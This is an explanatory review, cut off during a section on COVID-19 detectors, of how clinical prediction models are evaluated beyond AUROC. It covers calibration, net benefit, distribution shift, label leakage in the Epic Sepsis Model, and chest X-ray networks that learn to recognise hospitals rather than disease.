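# Evaluating clinical AI beyond discrimination metrics: distribution shift, causal robustness and personalisation from little data

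## What clinical benchmarks measure and what they leave out

A clinical prediction model takes data about a patient, such as age, laboratory results or a chest X-ray, and returns a probability that the patient has a disease or will develop one. These models range from regression formulas with half a dozen inputs to large neural networks that process a whole hospital record. Researchers usually evaluate them by holding back part of a historical dataset, running the finished model on it, and reporting how well its scores separate patients who had the outcome from those who did not. This property is called discrimination, and its usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC).

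A high AUROC is useful, but it leaves several questions open. A doctor who reads "10% risk" wants to know whether about ten in a hundred such patients fall ill. A hospital that buys a model wants to know whether it will work on its own patients, since the hospital's scanners and treatment practices may differ from those behind the training data. Acting on a prediction may also change the predicted outcome, which turns a statistical problem into a causal one.

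### Ranking patients

AUROC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who did not, with ties counting half. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. This probability equals the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which gives AUROC its name. The curve plots sensitivity (the share of patients with the outcome who score above a threshold) against the false alarm rate (the share of patients without the outcome who do) for every possible threshold.

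Ten invented patients show what the definition leaves out.

| Patient | Predicted risk | Same risk, halved | Had the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 30% | yes |
| B | 40% | 20% | no |
| C | 30% | 15% | no |
| D | 18% | 9% | no |
| E | 16% | 8% | yes |
| F | 14% | 7% | no |
| G | 8% | 4% | no |
| H | 6% | 3% | no |
| I | 5% | 2.5% | no |
| J | 3% | 1.5% | no |

Pairing each of the two patients who had the outcome, A and E, with each of the eight who didn't gives 16 pairs. A ranks above all eight, while E ranks above five and below B, C and D. The model therefore orders 13 of the 16 pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.81. Halving every predicted risk changes neither the ranking nor the AUROC. But if doctors treat everyone with a predicted risk of at least 10%, the original predictions lead them to treat six patients, including both who need it. With the halved predictions, they treat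 only A, B and C, so E goes untreated.

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, extend this point to a real model, ADNEX, which estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its risk estimates by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but no woman would then qualify for advanced cancer surgery.

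Published models with nearly the same AUROC can differ in calibration. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, cite a comparison of two British heart risk models on two million patients. QRISK2 had an AUROC of 0.771 and NICE Framingham 0.776. The risks predicted by QRISK2 matched the observed rates, while those predicted by NICE Framingham were too high. At the customary 20% threshold, QRISK2 would have selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and NICE Framingham 206. Choosing the model with the higher AUROC would therefore have led to overtreatment.

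### Calibration and net benefit

Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Its simplest form, calibration-in-the-large, compares the average prediction with the overall event rate. The original predictions in the table add up to 2.0 expected events, and two occurred; the halved ones add up to 1.0. Statisticians often express the gap as a calibration intercept. They fit the equation

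log odds of the outcome = a + log odds of the predicted risk

and read off a. Zero is ideal, and a negative value means that the predictions are too high on average.

The calibration slope measures whether the predictions have the right spread. It is a second free number in the equation, b, which multiplies the log odds of the predicted risk and should equal 1. If b is below 1, the predictions are too extreme, meaning too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones. With a slope of 0.58, if two patients' predicted odds differ tenfold, their actual odds differ by a factor of about 3.8 (10 to the power 0.58). A common cause of a slope below 1 is overfitting, where a model too flexible for its data fits random noise.

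Neither number shows whether decisions improve. For that, researchers use net benefit at a treatment threshold p:

net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × p/(1 − p)

Here TP is the number of true positives (patients above the threshold who have the outcome), FP is the number of false positives, and n is the total number of patients. The threshold sets the weight on false positives. A doctor who treats at 10% accepts up to nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one, so each false positive subtracts one ninth of what a true positive adds. In the table, the original predictions have a net benefit of 2/10 − 4/10 × 1/9, or 0.156. The halved predictions have an AUROC of 0.81, but their net benefit is 0.078, which is lower than the 0.111 from treating all ten patients without a model.

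Even a model that performs well can add less than its AUROC suggests. In the ovarian data that Van Calster and colleagues analyse, ADNEX has an AUROC of 0.91. At a 10% threshold, its net benefit is 0.443, compared with 0.428 for advanced surgery for every woman, calculated from their counts. The difference is equivalent to avoiding about 13 unnecessary operations per 100 women. This is a real gain, but its size can't be inferred from the AUROC. Because nearly half the women had cancer and the threshold is low, operating on everyone is already a strong policy.

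A treatment threshold also has to suit the model used to estimate risk. Among 50,123 primary care patients, the mean predicted ten-year risk of heart attack or stroke was 7.5% with the older Pooled Cohort Equations and 3.6% with the newer PREVENT equations. *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility* reports that switching equations alone would cut statin eligibility by 78.2% among those not already taking the drugs. The 2026 US guideline adopted PREVENT but also lowered the threshold for intermediate risk from 7.5% to 5% and added other grounds for treatment. *Changes in statin therapy eligibility under the 2026 versus 2018 dyslipidemia guidelines* (Spitz, Metlock and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the eligible share of adults rises from 39.8% to 54.3% as a result.

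### A model that kept its ranking and lost its probabilities

A recent hospital study shows the same gap appearing within months. Zhan, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients*, built a model to predict which patients will wake from surgery with thirst of 4 or more on a scale from 0 to 10, a common problem. Its six inputs include blood loss, the length of the operation and use of the heart drug esmolol. The team trained the model on 650 patients at one hospital in Nanjing, tested it on 278 others from the same period, and then ran it unchanged on 152 patients from the following months.

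| | Same-period test (278 patients) | Later cohort (152 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.905 | 0.881 |
| Calibration intercept | −0.03 | −1.23 |
| Calibration slope | 1.05 | 0.58 |
| Sensitivity at a 50% threshold | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Specificity at a 50% threshold | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Patients above the threshold | 55% | 70% |
| Patients with the outcome | 53% | 51% |

The drop in AUROC could be due to chance. *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that the standard error of an AUROC is up to 1/(2√N), where N is the size of the smaller outcome group. With 75 patients in that group, the standard error could be nearly 0.06. The loss of calibration is larger than chance would explain, since the 95% interval for the slope runs from 0.45 to 0.79, well below 1. Specificity, the share of patients without the outcome whom the model places below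 the threshold, fell from 0.81 to 0.57, so the model classed 32 of the 75 patients without serious thirst as high risk.

The cause of the failure is harder to identify. Ordinary overfitting would also have shown up in the same-period test, where the slope was fine. Zhan and colleagues compared each of the six inputs between the periods and found no significant difference, and thirst was about as common as before. Yet the same fixed formula put 70% of the later patients above the threshold, compared with 55% in the earlier test. The inputs must have occurred in different combinations, or differed in some way that comparing medians and percentages misses. Most papers check each variable separately, so they would miss such a change.

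The model still had some use in the later cohort. At a 50% threshold, its net benefit there works out at 0.28, compared with 0.01 for treating everyone. Zhan and colleagues conclude that it can still help nurses decide whom to check first, but that nobody should act on its probabilities until it is recalibrated and tested again on new patients. That seems right, though 152 patients from one hospital is a small sample. Van Calster and colleagues mention a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the outcome and 200 without for drawing a full calibration curve.

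*Discordance between reported discrimination and translational-readiness evidence in AI-based ASCVD prediction* (Liu, Arena and colleagues, 2026) audited 101 models for predicting atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease (ASCVD), the artery disease behind most heart attacks and many strokes. The models came from papers published between January 2020 and March 2026, and their median AUROC, or its equivalent for survival data, was 0.790. The source papers reported no usable measure of calibration for 58.4% of the models, no external validation (a test of the fixed model on patients from another place or period) for 82.2%, and no analysis of net benefit or anything similar for 49.5%. Only seven models met the audit's minimum standard, which required external validation, a decision analysis and at most one gap out of five.

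Higher discrimination was not associated with more careful testing. Its correlation with the number of gaps was −0.08, indistinguishable from zero, and the top quarter of models had about as many gaps as the rest. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a team may have checked calibration without reporting it, and that a yes-or-no code does not separate partial or flawed validation from none. About half the models were variants of Cox regression, a standard method for survival data, and only three were single-source deep learning models, so the figures describe conventional risk scores better than the newest systems.

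### Why researchers keep using AUROC

Studies report AUROC partly because it is convenient. *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) gives the usual reasons: it needs no threshold, does not change with prevalence, and allows comparison with earlier studies. The same paper notes that AUROC therefore does not show how prevalence affects the share of positive results that are correct. For example, a test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity can have the same AUROC in two groups of patients, but 80% of its positive results are correct where half the patients have the disease and only 17% where 5% have it.

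A better reason to use AUROC is that it measures how well a model ranks patients, which is hard to repair. A hospital can correct predictions with the wrong average or spread by fitting one or two numbers on local data, but this leaves patients in the same order, so it cannot fix a poor ranking. AUROC therefore also helps to locate a fault. *MIRROR* (2026) describes a chest X-ray model that, at the default threshold of 50%, never flagged 11 of its 14 findings in 12,000 test studies. For one of those 11 findings, the AUROC was 0.830. The ranking was sound, so the paper recommends a separate threshold for each finding rather than a bigger model.

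Specialists disagree about how severely to criticise AUROC. Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues, in *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, call evaluation by overall AUROC misleading because it treats all thresholds as equally relevant, while doctors work within a narrow range of them. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) goes further, and its author knows of no use of the curve that coherently informs a clinical decision. Van Calster and colleagues disagree that AUROC is misleading. In their view it measures separation and was never meant to weigh the consequences of errors, and they list it as essential alongside a calibration plot, net benefit and a plot of the predicted risks in each outcome group. None of them, however, would adopt a model on its AUROC alone. AUROC has a further limitation for models that follow patients over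 time, because a value pooled across patients can be high even if the model misses every change within individual patients.

### When the data change

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) opens with a fictional case. A team builds a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The model performs well at the team's own hospital but fails at another. Investigators see that the input data are distributed differently there and apply a standard correction, importance weighting, which gives more weight to training patients who resemble the new hospital's patients, but it barely helps. Somebody later notices that the two hospitals use different monitors, which give different readings for the same patient.

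Suppose the second monitor reads blood pressure 10 points too low. Many patients at the new hospital then appear to have low pressure, so weighting makes the model concentrate on training patients whose pressure really was low. Those patients were sick, unlike the new ones. No choice of weights can fix this mismatch, but adding 10 points to each reading does.

Shifts fall into four basic types. In the table, X is the inputs and Y is the outcome. The examples follow Butler and colleagues.

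| What shifts | Example | What changes and what stays | A remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient mix | A model trained on younger patients meets older ones | X changes; Y given X stays | Reweight the training patients |
| Prevalence | The disease is rarer but looks the same | Y changes; X given Y stays | Adjust the intercept |
| Measurement | Another device records the same illness differently | X given Y changes; Y stays | Correct the readings, or train on both devices |
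| Relation of features to outcome | A new treatment protocol changes what the features foretell | Y given X changes; X stays | Re-estimate the model, or drop the unstable feature |

If only the prevalence of a disease changes, adjusting a model's intercept corrects its predictions. By Bayes' rule, a patient's odds of disease are the odds in the population multiplied by a factor that depends on the patient's findings. Suppose prevalence falls from 20% to 10%, while the findings stay as common as before among people with the disease and among people without it. The population odds drop from 0.25 to 0.11, so every patient's odds are multiplied by 0.44, and a risk of 30% becomes 16%. On the log odds scale, this subtracts the same constant from every prediction, so the intercept should be lowered by that constant.

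Something similar happened with a British model of five-year survival in chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease that slowly narrows the airways. In *Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)*, Elayan, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) fitted the model to patients diagnosed between 2004 and 2012 and tested it on patients diagnosed over roughly the next two years. AUROC stayed near 0.79 and the slope at 0.99, but the model predicted that 76% of the later patients would survive, and 79% did. In London, a version fitted without London data predicted 75% survival, and the actual figure was 81%. Updating the intercept alone brought the average error close to zero. The thirst model's predictions would still have been too extreme after an intercept update, because its slope was also wrong.

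Different causes can produce the same change in the data. If patients with given readings now fall ill more often, the biology or the treatment may have changed, an unrecorded factor such as poverty may have become more common, or the hospital may have begun to admit a different selection of patients. Butler and colleagues argue that statistics alone cannot distinguish these causes, and that someone who knows how the hospital produces its data must first draw a causal diagram. The definition of the label can also change. In 2016, the consensus definition of sepsis switched from signs of inflammation to signs of organ dysfunction, so a patient could gain or lose the diagnosis without any change in health.

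Their sepsis case is hypothetical, so it shows how misidentifying the shift leads to the wrong fix, but not how often this happens. They also concede that causal maps of real hospitals are often wrong or incomplete, and that several shifts usually occur at once in healthcare.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

A model trained on records estimates associations, such as how often patients similar to a given patient had a heart attack under whatever care their doctors gave them. An interventional question is about what would happen if someone set a variable from outside, such as how many of these patients would have a heart attack if all of them started a statin today. A counterfactual question is about what would have happened to a particular person if something in their past had been different, such as whether a man who had a heart attack without taking a statin would still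 have had it if he had taken one.

Randomised trials can estimate a treatment's average effect on a group, but ordinary patient records can be used for this only with assumptions about why some patients were treated and others were not. No dataset of real patients directly shows the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same patient under a different treatment. One attraction of simulated patients is that researchers can calculate this outcome, because they have specified what causes it.

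The difference matters for tools already in use. Lee, Onwuzurike and colleagues (2025), in *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure*, followed 193,885 Californians who were not on statins at the start. PREVENT and the older Pooled Cohort Equations ranked patients by risk about equally well, with discrimination scores of 0.723 and 0.725. PREVENT put 9,080 of them at a ten-year risk of 10% or more, while the older equations put about 40,000 there. Over the whole cohort, PREVENT's predictions were closer to the observed event rate, but nearly half the patients filled a statin prescription during the ten years, so that rate includes the effect of the drug. Among those who never filled one, PREVENT underestimated risk: in the group with an average prediction of 8.6%, 13.5% had an event. A doctor deciding whether to start a statin needs to know the patient's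 risk without it, which is an intervention question. A model can have excellent calibration for usual care and still get that risk wrong.

The comparison does not establish the untreated risk, though. A patient who had a heart attack in the first year had little time to fill a prescription beforehand, so was more likely to be counted in the untreated group. This alone would raise that group's event rate.

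Shortcuts are a recurring problem for models that learn from association. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't part of the disease. For example, dermatologists often mark suspicious moles with ink. Butler and colleagues describe how a skin cancer model can learn to associate these markings with malignancy and then do worse at a clinic that marks moles differently.

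The other is confounding by indication, which occurs when doctors give a treatment to patients who are already sicker, so the treatment looks like a cause or a sign of the bad outcome. Butler and colleagues give the example of donepezil, a dementia drug. At a clinic that prescribes it only once symptoms are advanced, a prescription is a reliable sign that severe dementia is near. A model trained there will wrongly predict severe dementia for patients elsewhere who got the drug at the first signs. Such a model can be accurate on records from where it was trained and still do harm once it guides care, as a pneumonia model would have done to patients with asthma. The strongest predictor in the thirst model was esmolol, and Zhan and colleagues warn that the drug may only be a marker of more complicated operations and sicker patients.

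## The Epic Sepsis Model at hospitals outside its development data

Epic Systems, a US company, sells the electronic record software that more than half of American hospitals use. In 2018 it added the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff that a patient may be about to develop sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals turned it on. The model calculates a score from 0 to 100 from the patient's record several times an hour. Each hospital chooses the score at which an alert appears.

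The first version was a penalised logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted inputs, with the weights kept small to limit overfitting. According to Healthcare Innovation, Epic built it on data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The formula is proprietary, but its inputs include antibiotics. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

That figure depends on how Epic defined sepsis. Karandeep Singh, a University of Michigan researcher who later tested the model, explains the definition in the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and set the onset at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model therefore learned to predict whether and when clinicians would recognise sepsis.

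### The Michigan validation

In 2021 Singh, Andrew Wong and others published a test of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients at Michigan's academic medical centre, using a definition of sepsis closer to the one federal agencies use. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalisations, or 7%. The model's AUROC was 0.63.

At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, 18% of the total, and 843 of these had sepsis. Its sensitivity was 33% and its positive predictive value (the share of flagged patients who have the outcome) was 12%, so staff would check about eight flagged patients to find one case. Healthcare Innovation reports that clinicians who responded to every alert would need 109 evaluations to find one patient who would develop sepsis within the next four hours.

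The model could have helped most in the sepsis cases that clinicians were slow to treat. According to the published counts, clinicians had not given antibiotics by three hours after onset in roughly 870 sepsis cases, and the model flagged 183 of these (21%). It also flagged 17% of hospitalisations without sepsis, so it was only slightly more likely to flag a case that clinicians were slow to treat than a patient without sepsis.

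Epic disputed the study in a statement quoted by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company argued that the researchers had skipped the tuning that hospitals do before using the model, and had picked a low threshold that would suit a rapid response team, whereas attending physicians and nurses would use a higher one. But the study's threshold of 6 is within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic itself recommended, and changing the threshold doesn't change the AUROC. TechTarget also describes a comparison at five hospitals in which, at higher thresholds, the model was more accurate than simpler sepsis scores but gave its warnings later. Becker's Hospital Review reports that Epic answered criticism about timeliness by saying that most customers use lower thresholds, which bring earlier alerts. Both of Epic's replies are correct, but a hospital can't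 have both the fewer false alarms of a higher threshold and the earlier warnings of a lower one.

Epic's better argument was that the model would probably have caught the 183 patients when clinicians might have missed them. Sepsis is deadly enough that catching them could justify many false alarms. At Michigan, the model flagged 38 patients for each of the 183. That may be acceptable if an alert means a quick look by a nurse, but it is harder to defend if an alert means a course of antibiotics.

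Singh said that Epic and the Michigan researchers defined the onset of sepsis differently, and did not accuse Epic of a miscalculation. The fall from about 0.8 to 0.63 therefore reflects both a different hospital and a different definition of the outcome, and we can't tell from the Michigan study alone how much each contributed.

### Variation between hospitals

*Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Lyons, Hofford and colleagues, 2023) compared the model's performance at nine hospitals in one network. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more patients with cancer, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other conditions in very sick patients,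 and that such models may be most useful at hospitals with less severe cases.

If that explanation is right, the lower score reflects a shift in patient mix, and the formula may still work. Where nearly every patient has a fast pulse and abnormal blood results, even a model with correct probabilities will rank patients less well, because their true risks lie closer together. Retraining might improve the model a little, but it can't widen the differences in those risks.

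### Scores that rise after the doctor has acted

Suppose a man comes into hospital with a fever and the model gives him a score of 4. In the third hour, a doctor suspects a serious infection and orders antibiotics and blood cultures, which test for bacteria in the blood. The model uses the antibiotic order as an input, and his score rises to 9. In the sixth hour he meets the criteria for sepsis, and the next day, in intensive care, his score reaches 40. A woman on the same ward never develops sepsis or has these orders, and her score peaks at 5.

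Studies usually represent each patient by the highest score before some cut-off time. If the cut-off is discharge, the man's score is 40 and he ranks above the woman, as he should. If it is the time he met the sepsis criteria, his score is 9 and he still ranks above her. If it is the doctor's first order, his score is 4 and he ranks below her. Only the last comparison tests whether the model could have given the doctor new information. In the other two, the inputs contain traces of a diagnosis somebody had already made, a problem researchers call label leakage.

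Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, applied these three cut-offs to the first version of the model in 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan. Their signs of suspicion were orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures or lactate, a blood test that helps show how severe an infection is.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
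|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first order as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The hospital, the patients and the definition of sepsis are the same in every row, so timing alone moved the AUROC from excellent to no better than chance. The AUROC also depended on which order set the cut-off. It was 0.61 for scores from before any fluids, but 0.53 for scores from before blood cultures, which doctors tend to order when they strongly suspect sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had placed at least one of the four orders before the patient met the criteria.

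Leakage explains only part of the drop, because prediction is also harder early in a stay, when the record contains less information. The median record held 22 clinical orders at the first sign of suspicion and 79 when the patient met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without clinicians' orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell by 0.15. This suggests that more than half of the Epic model's loss came from the harder task and the rest from its reliance on clinicians' behaviour.

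The method may also have underestimated both models. The median stay without sepsis lasted 86 hours, long enough for more than 250 scores, while the median patient with sepsis met the criteria after five hours. A longer stay gives more chances of a high maximum, which could push an AUROC below 0.5 even if the scores carry some information. The 0.47 is therefore weak evidence that early scores are worthless, but good evidence that the 0.87 is almost useless for judging early warning.

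### The second version

Epic released a new model in 2022 that combines many small decision trees. Epic used Sepsis-3, the 2016 consensus definition, to define sepsis in training, whereas the first version used billing codes. Hospitals can retrain the new model on their own records. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

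*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on the same 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. Each system had tuned the new version to its own data. The first version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and the new version did better at every site.

| Second version | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
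|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before sepsis criteria | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before the first order as well | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Sepsis cases excluded | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The most important result, in the second row, is that counting only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures now lowers measured performance by 0.01 to 0.03. Among the cases it caught, the model was ahead of the clinicians by a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours, depending on the site. On this evidence, the new version depends much less on what doctors have already done.

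*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, by Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), mostly agrees. The model ran silently at the hospitals studied, Mass General Brigham near Boston, so its alerts could not have prompted clinicians' orders. Under Sepsis-3, the AUROC was 0.89 overall and did not fall for scores from before blood cultures or antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 for scores from before the first lactate order. Dutta and colleagues conclude that performance before clinical recognition did not degrade significantly. That is too generous, although the drop is hard to interpret because a companion measure that tracks positive predictive value rose sharply at the same cut-off. The cut-off had probably changed which patients were in the comparison.

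The definition of the outcome also depends on clinicians. Under Sepsis-3, a patient has a suspected infection only if somebody orders both a culture and antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody notices therefore counts as not having it, and an alert for that patient counts as false. Predicting whom doctors are about to treat can also improve the model's measured performance, even if every score comes from before the order. Removing this dependence would require doctors to review charts for missed cases; no choice of cut-off would do it.

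Changing the definition moves the results even when nothing else changes. Dutta and colleagues scored the same predictions against three definitions:

| Definition | Main use | Cases | AUROC | Positive predictive value | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

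The last two columns use the threshold that best balances sensitivity and specificity for each definition. The model ranks patients best under SEP-1, but its positive predictive value is lower than under Sepsis-3, partly because SEP-1 counts fewer than half as many cases. Switching from billing codes to Sepsis-3 gave the model a more standard target, but a hospital that reports quality under SEP-1 still has to check the model against SEP-1.

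### What local training added

Epic has responded to recent criticism by saying that the older studies mostly tested its first-generation models. In a statement reported by Vaidya, the company cited the study of four health systems as independent validation of a model with built-in localisation. That study does support the new version when tuned, but Wong and colleagues say they can't judge it without tuning because every site had tuned it.

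In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second version with no local training at the Tufts hospitals in Massachusetts, which is the nearest thing to a control. Its AUROC, calculated once per hospitalisation, was 0.86, in the middle of the range for the tuned models. The patients were different, so this doesn't show that tuning is useless, but the improvement over the first version may owe more to the new model and its new outcome than to local training. Even after tuning, the score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across hospitals, so a threshold copied from another hospital could miss many patients or overwhelm staff with alerts.

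Differences in results between hospitals also reflect which patients are included. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of the encounters were emergency visits by people who went home, and only 0.3% of those had sepsis. The AUROC was 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department, compared with 0.89 overall. Part of the overall AUROC comes from separating very sick people from people with minor complaints, which clinicians can do without a model.

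The exclusions in Wong and colleagues' study also make the model look better than it is. Following Epic's advice, they left out patients who met the sepsis criteria within the first hour and had no blood count yet, because early scores without one are unreliable. At Michigan this removed 30% of the cases. If these count as missed, sensitivity there falls from 60% to 42%.

### The cost of repeated alerts

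Nurses see repeated scores during a hospitalisation, not just one, and at each alert they have to judge whether the patient will develop sepsis soon. Tuttle and colleagues also evaluated the Tufts data this way, testing each hour whether the patient's highest score in the past two hours predicted sepsis in the next eight. The AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62 and the positive predictive value from 14.5% to 4%, which means 24 false alerts for every true one.

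Other teams have found better results for single predictions, such as the AUROC of 0.84 that Dutta and colleagues report for sepsis within eight hours. Local training may account for part of the gap, but the calculations also differ. Tuttle and colleagues averaged the AUROCs for each hour after admission, so the model was tested on ranking patients at the same point in their stay. A pooled AUROC also rises when a model scores patients higher in the first hours, when most sepsis begins. The hourly measure is closer to what a ward needs, since staff already know how long a patient has been there.

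Hospitals often mute a patient's alerts for some hours after the first one. In Wong and colleagues' simulation, muting alerts for eight hours greatly reduced their number, but most of the remaining alerts were still false. When Tuttle and colleagues muted alerts for eight hours, the hourly AUROC dropped to 0.53. Their likely explanation is that a false alarm soon after admission mutes a later alert that would have been correct. The same software can therefore perform differently at two hospitals with identical patients if their muting rules differ.

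The strongest reason to use the model would be fewer deaths. Epic has cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that associated the first version with a 4% reduction in sepsis mortality. Dutta and colleagues discuss a before-and-after study by Cull and colleagues, in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower once alerts began. However, that study identified sepsis from billing codes, and a campaign against sepsis leads staff to diagnose milder cases, which lowers the death rate even if no patient does better. Neither Wong and colleagues nor Dutta and colleagues measured the second version's effect on deaths. Dutta and colleagues found a net benefit, but only at low treatment thresholds, where a false alarm does little harm. The score is therefore easier to justify as a reason to reassess a patient than as a reason to start treatment.

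## Chest X-ray models that recognise the hospital instead of the disease

The Epic Sepsis Model's listed inputs include antibiotics, so researchers had an obvious possible explanation when its scores rose after doctors had acted. An image model has no list of named inputs to check, because it takes in the brightness of tens of thousands of pixels and can use anything visible in them as a predictor. Besides the lungs, a chest X-ray shows tubes, wires, the effects of the scanner's contrast settings, and the metal letter a technician places in the corner to mark left or right.

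Most of the models below are convolutional neural networks, which pass an image through many layers of small filters and convert the result into a probability. Training adjusts millions of weights to bring the predicted probabilities closer to the labels, and any pattern that predicts the label helps. If most pneumonia images come from one hospital, detecting that hospital's style of marker reduces the error, just as detecting a white patch in the lung does. The marker is often easier to detect because it looks similar in every image. A model that relies on the marker has learned a shortcut, and the usual test doesn't reveal this because the held-back images come from the same hospitals.

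### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. A model trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images together had an AUROC of 0.931 on new patients from the same two sources and 0.815 on the Indiana images.

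The network's AUROC of 0.931 came from pooling patients from Mount Sinai and NIH. Its AUROC was only 0.805 among Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 among NIH patients alone, so it did no better at the hospitals it was trained on than in Indiana. The 0.12 drop in Indiana therefore doesn't show that the network got worse by moving to a new hospital. By the published prevalences, about nine in ten of the pneumonia images in the pooled test came from Mount Sinai, and about eight in ten of the others came from NIH. Knowing the hospital was therefore enough to rank the two patients correctly in roughly 73% of the pairs that the AUROC counts. Ranking patients by hospital alone, without using the images, gave an AUROC of 0.861.

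The network could use this only if it could tell the hospitals apart. Zech and colleagues trained a second network to identify the source of each image, which it did correctly for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. In a sample of NIH images, an average of 36 of the 49 regions were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty, so covering the metal markers would not have prevented the network from telling the hospitals apart.

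That still doesn't prove that the pneumonia network relied on recognising the hospital. To test this, the team built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In each set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and the sets differed only in how those cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | AUROC at both hospitals together | AUROC in Indiana |
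|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When pneumonia was equally common at the training hospitals, the network performed about as well in Indiana as it did on their images. As the gap in prevalence widened, it scored higher at the training hospitals and tended to score lower in Indiana. Only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so each figure in the last column could be off by almost 0.1, but the rise at the training hospitals is clear and occurs whichever one has more cases.

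A model trained and tested at one hospital can still rely on where an X-ray was taken instead of signs of disease. Within Mount Sinai, a network separated portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% versus 32.8%). The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed the reversal only when they looked through the images by hand.

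### COVID-19 and the source of the images

Early in the pandemic, many teams trained COVID-19 detectors on positive images from one source and negative images from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, call this near worst-case confounding, because every systematic difference between the sources predicts the label perfectly. A system can "just learn to recognize datasets", as Janizek told the University of Washington's computer science school (Allen School, 2021).

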